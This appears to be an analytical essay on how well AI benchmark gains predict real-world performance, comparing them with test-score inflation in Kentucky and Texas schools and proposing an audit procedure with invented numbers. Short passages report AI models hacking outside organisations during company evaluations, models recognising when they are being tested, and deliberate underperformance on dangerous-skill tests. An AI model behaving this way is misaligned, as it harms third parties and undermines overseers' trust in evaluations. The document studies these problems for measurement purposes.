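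This is close to what a carry-over ratio requires, since it compares two versions of the same product on a test and in use. But there are only five cases, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell review tools. Developers may also act on comments because they are easy to address rather than important. The agreement is still good evidence that scores on a small, carefully built test can match results in real use.

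### Mathematics, laboratory work and hacking

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test because they have no known answers that could have leaked into the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark. With a fixed budget, it solved 2 of 68 (2.9%) open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The other models in that comparison solved none.

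The result fits the ranking, since the model with the very high benchmark score was the only one to solve an open problem. But two solutions are weak evidence even for the ranking, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would have solved both about half the time.

The 97.6% score on FrontierMath would have been useless for predicting the success rate on the Erdős problems, which was 2.9%. This gap doesn't show that the benchmark score was inflated, because FrontierMath problems have known answers, while mathematicians have not yet solved the Erdős problems. To measure how gains on the benchmark carry over to open problems, researchers would have to run several generations of models on the same set of problems with the same budget, and get enough solutions to tell the generations apart.

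In laboratory biology, the best available trial is also limited by small numbers. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. On the main outcome, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of one success.

An approximate 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a 9-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a 6-point increase. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped on this outcome, but it can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. So few people succeeded in either group that the comparison provides little information. Hua's merge rates are equally uninformative because almost everyone succeeded. The trial also covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether later gains on written biology tests carried over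 to the laboratory.

In hacking, rising benchmark scores foreshadowed real intrusions in 2026, including some by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models while the companies were evaluating them. These intrusions affected outside organisations, so the models' skill extended beyond the benchmark tasks. The incidents don't give a success rate, because the number of failed or unnoticed attempts is unknown. They are strong evidence that the capability exists but much weaker evidence of how fast it is growing.

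## Checking whether the link holds over time

A correlation between benchmark scores and real work describes how models differ at one date. A forecast depends on what happens between dates, and the two can come apart. Suppose three developers each release a model in one year and a successor in the next:

| | First year | Second year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 40, 50, 60 | 60, 70, 80 | 20 |
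| Outside performance | 32, 40, 48 | 38, 46, 54 | 6 |

In the first year, performance outside the benchmark is exactly 0.8 times the score, so an analyst forecasts that a 20-point score gain will bring a 16-point gain outside. The actual outside gain is 6 points, a carry-over ratio of 0.3. An analyst who only compared models from the same year would miss this, because in both years the correlation is perfect and a model that scores 10 points higher than another does 8 points better outside.

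Education researchers have studied this problem longest, because governments have rewarded and punished schools for test scores for decades. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook chapter on school accountability, credits Koretz and Hamilton with convincingly showing that validity evidence gathered when little depended on a test is inadequate once officials use the test to hold schools accountable. The same applies to evidence that researchers collect when a benchmark is new.

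### Kentucky and Texas

The usual check compares a state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of samples of American students. NAEP serves as an audit test, a second test of the same ability that hardly anyone has a reason to prepare for, because it produces no scores for individual students or schools.

From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on KIRIS, the state's high-stakes test, but slipped slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008), so the carry-over ratio was slightly negative. In maths, a 1998 study by Koretz and Barron found that NAEP gains were about a quarter as large as KIRIS gains, a ratio of about 0.25 (summarised in National Research Council, *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education*, 2011). But Kentucky's NAEP gains were typical of other states, so they may have had little to do with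 KIRIS.

In Texas, students had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on TAAS and NAEP in standard deviations, dividing each change in average score by the spread of students' scores. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. On TAAS, they rose by 0.31 for white students and by up to 0.49 for students of colour. The carry-over ratio was therefore about 0.13/0.31 = 0.42 for white students and could have been as low as 0.15/0.49 = 0.31 for students of colour.

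These ratios may flatter the Texas programme, since reading on NAEP improved across the country. White fourth graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white fourth graders nationally, so about 0.05 of their gain was part of a national trend. If that trend also added 0.05 to their TAAS scores, the gains particular to Texas were 0.08 on NAEP and 0.26 on TAAS, a ratio of 0.31. Students of colour in Texas did not gain more than their counterparts elsewhere, so their ratio on this basis was zero or less. (Klein and colleagues also report much larger gains on TAAS than on NAEP in maths, but for different four-year periods, so a ratio would mean less.)

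The gap between Black and white students narrowed substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. One plausible explanation is that schools with many poor and minority students were under the most pressure and drilled their students hardest. If so, scores on the high-stakes test were misleading about which students gained more, as well as about how much they gained.

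Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS. The correlation between TAAS maths and another maths test was 0.46 across students but only 0.02 across schools' average scores. Averaging normally strengthens such correlations because it reduces chance errors. The correlations among the three other tests did rise, from 0.53–0.57 across students to 0.71–0.88 across schools.

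If this result is right, TAAS scores could distinguish strong students from weak ones but not strong schools from weak ones. Schools decided how much to prepare for the test, much as developers do for AI models. With 20 schools, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, so it was clearly weaker than the correlations among the other tests. But the schools were all from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues hesitate to generalise from them. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* criticises the sample more strongly, because TAAS scores in the 20 schools had almost no correlation with students' poverty, whereas across all Texas schools the two are strongly related, as usual.

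### How scores become inflated

Koretz calls gains that don't reflect better mastery of the subject "score inflation". A test can only sample a subject, and the National Research Council imagines one that covers three quarters of eighth-grade maths. Suppose teachers respond by moving lesson time to the part it covers, so that mastery of that part rises by 8 points and mastery of the rest falls by 4. The test score rises by 8, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 points, so the carry-over ratio is about 0.63. The score gain is inflated even though nobody has cheated and students have learned the tested material.

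Coaching can lower the ratio further. For example, students might memorise the two sets of side lengths that appear most often in right-angled triangle questions, instead of learning the Pythagorean theorem. If half of the 8-point gain comes from tricks like this, mastery of the tested part rises by only 4 points and mastery of the whole subject by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The ratio is then 0.25.

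Coaching works only if teachers can predict the test. Koretz pointed out in Education Week (2008) that they usually can, because content, format and scoring change little from year to year. Texas wrote a new version of TAAS every year but published the old questions, and each version looked much like the last. Some questions on state tests are copies of earlier ones with minor details changed.

Teachers in Kentucky were sceptical of their schools' score gains. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked them what had caused the gains. More than half said familiarity with the test had contributed a great deal, and more than half said the same about practice materials. Only 16% said this about broad improvements in knowledge and skill. These are opinions, but teachers had little reason to understate their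 own success.

The way officials summarise scores also affects who improves. When Chicago began to hold schools accountable in 1996, and again under a federal law in 2002, the largest gains were among students somewhat below the middle, close to the pass mark. The top tenth gained little or nothing, and the bottom fifth stayed level or fell. So a carry-over ratio measured when officials used average scores may not hold once they count passes, even if the questions stay the same.

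### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

One objection to these comparisons is that a state test and NAEP cover different material. Education Next calls it unsurprising that Texas students improved more on a test that follows the Texas curriculum than on a generic one. It also cites an earlier study from RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked. That study used seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996, adjusted for students' backgrounds, and rated Texas's NAEP gains highly. Education Next argues that small amounts of imperfect data can support very different conclusions.

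Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not protect it from inflation. Teachers can still neglect material that the test leaves out but that matters for the conclusion people draw from the score. Kentucky's test was based on the state's standards and partly reflected NAEP's plan, yet some of the most serious examples of inflation come from it.

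How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A smaller gain on NAEP would not contradict a claim that Texas students had learned more of the Texas curriculum, but if the claim is that they read better, the gain should show up on any good reading test. Similarly, a developer can defend a low carry-over ratio for a Python bug-fixing benchmark by claiming only that the model fixes Python bugs, but then the gain is no basis for a forecast about programming in general.

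Giving an old test again avoids much of the difficulty, because the test's content has not changed. Scores on a new state test tend to rise for three or four years and then level off. Four years after a large school district replaced its test, Koretz and three colleagues gave students there the old one. Scores on the new test had risen since its introduction, but scores on the old test had fallen. Teachers may have stopped covering some of the old material, but if so, the gains on the new test did not reflect better learning of the whole subject.

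*Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes this study in particular, objecting that neither the district nor its tests have been identified. It calls the evidence that high stakes cause inflation "less than abundant" and puts more weight on deliberate cheating by educators. Cheating and coaching both lower the carry-over ratio, so the cause hardly matters for a forecast. It does matter for the remedy, because better security stops cheating but not coaching with legitimate practice questions.

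School tests are sometimes more reliable than this. From 2003 to 2007, results on state tests and NAEP generally moved in the same direction, though gains were smaller on NAEP. Even within Kentucky, the ratio was lower in reading than in maths, so an analyst can't apply the same discount to every test.

### Rising IQ scores

A test's meaning can also change when no school or company is trying to raise the score. During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by roughly three points (0.2 standard deviations) a decade in many countries. Within a generation, people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is the main evidence for a general factor of intelligence. This pattern does not establish that the general factor also rose between generations.

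If the score gains came from a rise in the general factor, subtests that load more heavily on that factor should gain more. Suppose the general factor rises by 0.5 standard deviations. A subtest with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one with a loading of 0.4 should rise by 0.2. If the first instead rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, something besides the general factor has changed. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying abilities can expect the same scores on each part of it, whatever their generation. A vocabulary question violates this if a popular film has since made its key word familiar to everyone.

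Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues tested this in 2004 with data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. They found that the tests were not fully invariant across generations, so the gains could not have come only from increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. This doesn't mean the gains were worthless or that the tests were bad at comparing people of the same age.

An analyst could run the same check on AI models by estimating each benchmark's loading from models released in one year and seeing whether the next year's gains were proportional to the loadings. Disproportionate gains would be evidence against a purely general improvement, but proportional gains would be weaker evidence for one, because preparing models for all the popular benchmarks together could also produce them.

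### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they don't

Epoch AI has made a comparison similar to the one between state tests and NAEP. In an appendix to the paper on its capabilities index, Epoch examined whether models look more capable on benchmarks that developers care about. It called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. To keep the two groups about equally hard, it used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Nine of these, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, counted as optimized-for. Epoch compared them with the ten others that had the most scores.

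Epoch estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on a common scale, Epoch included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor. (The paper reports 20 anchors, but the groups of nine and ten benchmarks total 19.) On average, the capability estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year's progress, which is consistent with its estimate of 0.69 units a year since April 2024. At its average rate for the whole period, 0.55 units a year, the difference would be more than a fifth of a year's progress.

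Any two groups of benchmarks will give slightly different results, so Epoch needed to know how large a difference to expect by chance. For each anchor, it randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times, each time estimating capabilities from both groups and recording the difference. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random splits produced a difference as large as the real one, with an average of 22%. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, so Epoch found no significant evidence that developers had optimised for these benchmarks or reported their scores selectively.

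The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the random differences roughly follow a normal distribution, an average of 22% implies that the real difference needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to reach significance, depending on whether Epoch counted differences in both directions. At 0.55 units a year, that is four to six months of progress.

The definition of "optimized-for" is also very loose. A single developer's report is enough to put a benchmark in that group for every model, including models from companies that never trained for it. A developer can also train for a benchmark without publishing a score. The two groups also contain similar tests. OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, is in the optimized-for group, while Epoch lists OSUniverse, another test of computer use, as not optimized-for. Training for one would probably help with the other.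 If preparation added 0.5 units on the optimized-for group and 0.4 on the other group, the comparison would show a difference of only 0.1.

The check can also miss even very heavy preparation if all developers do it to the same extent. In the equation behind the index, a score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose preparation helps every model on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 as much as 0.3 extra units of capability would. The scores are then exactly what unprepared models would get on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.7. Because Epoch estimates difficulty from the same scores, it would conclude that the benchmark is easier and leave its capability estimates unchanged. Similarly, if the benefit of preparation grew in proportion to capability, it would look like a steeper slope. Epoch also tried to leave out models that were heavily optimised for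 a particular benchmark, which makes sense for the index but removes some of the clearest cases of adaptation.

A better check would estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope from models released before a certain date and then hold those estimates fixed. If later models gained 0.6 units on the reported benchmarks and 0.3 on the unreported ones, lower difficulty estimates for the reported benchmarks could no longer hide the difference. Like the studies of Kentucky and Texas, this check would compare gains instead of levels.

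### Saturation and test recognition

The link between a benchmark and outside performance can fail even when nobody has prepared for the test. One cause is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 95% on a 500-question test and its successor has a true rate of 97%. The expected gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The successor could be far better at hard tasks outside the benchmark, but an analyst who forecasts from the score gain would expect almost no progress.

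Saturation can also distort comparisons. When the strongest students can't score any higher, weaker ones seem to catch up even if the real gap stays the same. In the 20 Texas schools, 7% of students answered at least 95% of TAAS reading questions correctly, and 9% did so in maths, although most came from poor families. Klein and colleagues think this ceiling may have narrowed the score gap between Black and white students on TAAS. It would also have held down overall TAAS gains, so without it the disagreement with NAEP would have been even larger.

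Another cause is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Benchmark questions tend to be tidier than real requests, with all the information in one place and one correct answer. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.92 for people. This result does not show how much a model's behaviour changes when it detects a test.

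Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks when it recognises a test and takes extra care, and 70% otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the benchmark's tasks, it scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72%. If its successor has the same two success rates but recognises 90% of the tasks, it scores 79%, a rise of 7 points with no change in performance on real work. Scores can also be too low if a model deliberately does worse in tests of dangerous skills.

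NAEP has a similar problem, because students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Klein and colleagues argue that this should not bias score gains as long as effort stays about the same from year to year. That condition is doubtful for AI models, because a more capable model is probably better at recognising tests. Keeping the test private does not solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. The tasks also have to look like real work, for instance by being drawn from users' requests.

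### A monitoring procedure with invented numbers

The National Research Council recommends checking high-stakes tests for inflation, for example against low-stakes tests, and Klein and colleagues suggest periodic audits. These ideas can be adapted to a public coding benchmark by comparing gains on the benchmark with gains on an audit test, both measured on standardised scales. Over the past year, models gained 10 points on the benchmark and 8 on the audit test, so the carry-over ratio was 0.8, with a standard error of 0.1.

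1. In January, before the next models exist, an analyst publishes a forecast that the coming year's gain on the audit test will be 0.8 times the gain on the benchmark.
2. An independent group holds the audit test, which consists of 600 programming tasks from real requests. It publishes only average gains across developers, so no company can advertise its own result.
3. In December, the group runs the leading models from the start and the end of the year on both tests, with the same harness and budget.
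4. The analyst compares the gains and calculates how uncertain they are.
5. The group replaces the tasks that developers are most likely to have seen.

In January, the analyst also commits to two rules. If the 95% interval for the audit gain's shortfall from the forecast is entirely above zero, the analyst stops using the ratio of 0.8. If the 95% interval for the new carry-over ratio is entirely below 0.5, the analyst gives up the capability reading for this benchmark. The cutoff is 0.5 because, under the capability reading, most of the score gain comes from general capability. This cutoff assumes that preparation doesn't help on the audit test and that nothing else affects the gains.

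Suppose the December results show a gain of 12 on the benchmark, with a standard error of 1.0, and 4.8 on the audit test, with a standard error of 1.5. The forecast was 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the shortfall is 4.8. Its standard error combines the errors in the audit gain, the benchmark gain and the old ratio:

√(1.5² + (0.8 × 1.0)² + (12 × 0.1)²) ≈ 2.1.

The 95% interval for the shortfall, 0.7 to 8.9, excludes zero, so the analyst stops using the old ratio. The new ratio is 4.8/12 = 0.4, with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.65. Because this interval includes values above 0.5, the analyst can't yet reject the capability reading.

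In the second year, the benchmark rises by another 12 but the audit test by only another 2.4. Over both years the gains are 24 and 7.2, so the ratio is 0.3. The longer period makes the ratio more precise, because the benchmark gain has doubled while the errors at the first and last dates are about the same size. The interval now runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, and the analyst gives up the capability reading.

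Without rules set in advance, the analyst could have dismissed the first result as a bad year and the second as a fault in the audit test. Rules also limit false alarms, which are common when people look for changes in a trend. When Epoch AI tested its method for detecting acceleration on simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

The new tasks introduced in step 5 may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. Texas dealt with this problem by including unscored trial questions in each year's test and using them to link one version to the next. The audit group can run last year's model on both the retired tasks and their replacements. If it solves 50% of the retired tasks and 44% of the replacements, the replacements are harder, and the group can adjust the new model's result for the difference. Because this adjustment is an estimate,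 the intervals above should be somewhat wider.

The group can also check whether the audit test has leaked by comparing results on old and new tasks. If, after adjustment for difficulty, a new model gains 12 points on old tasks but only 5 on new tasks of the same kind, developers have probably learned something about the old ones. Koretz and a colleague have proposed building a similar check into school tests. The group has to vary the kinds of task as well as the tasks themselves, because developers also learn from repeated private tests which kinds to expect.

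The group should repeat the comparison whenever the incentives change, for instance when a regulator adopts the benchmark as a pass mark or a large customer starts buying based on its scores. The group also needs a new audit test if companies learn their results on the current one and begin to advertise them, because they then have a reason to prepare for it.
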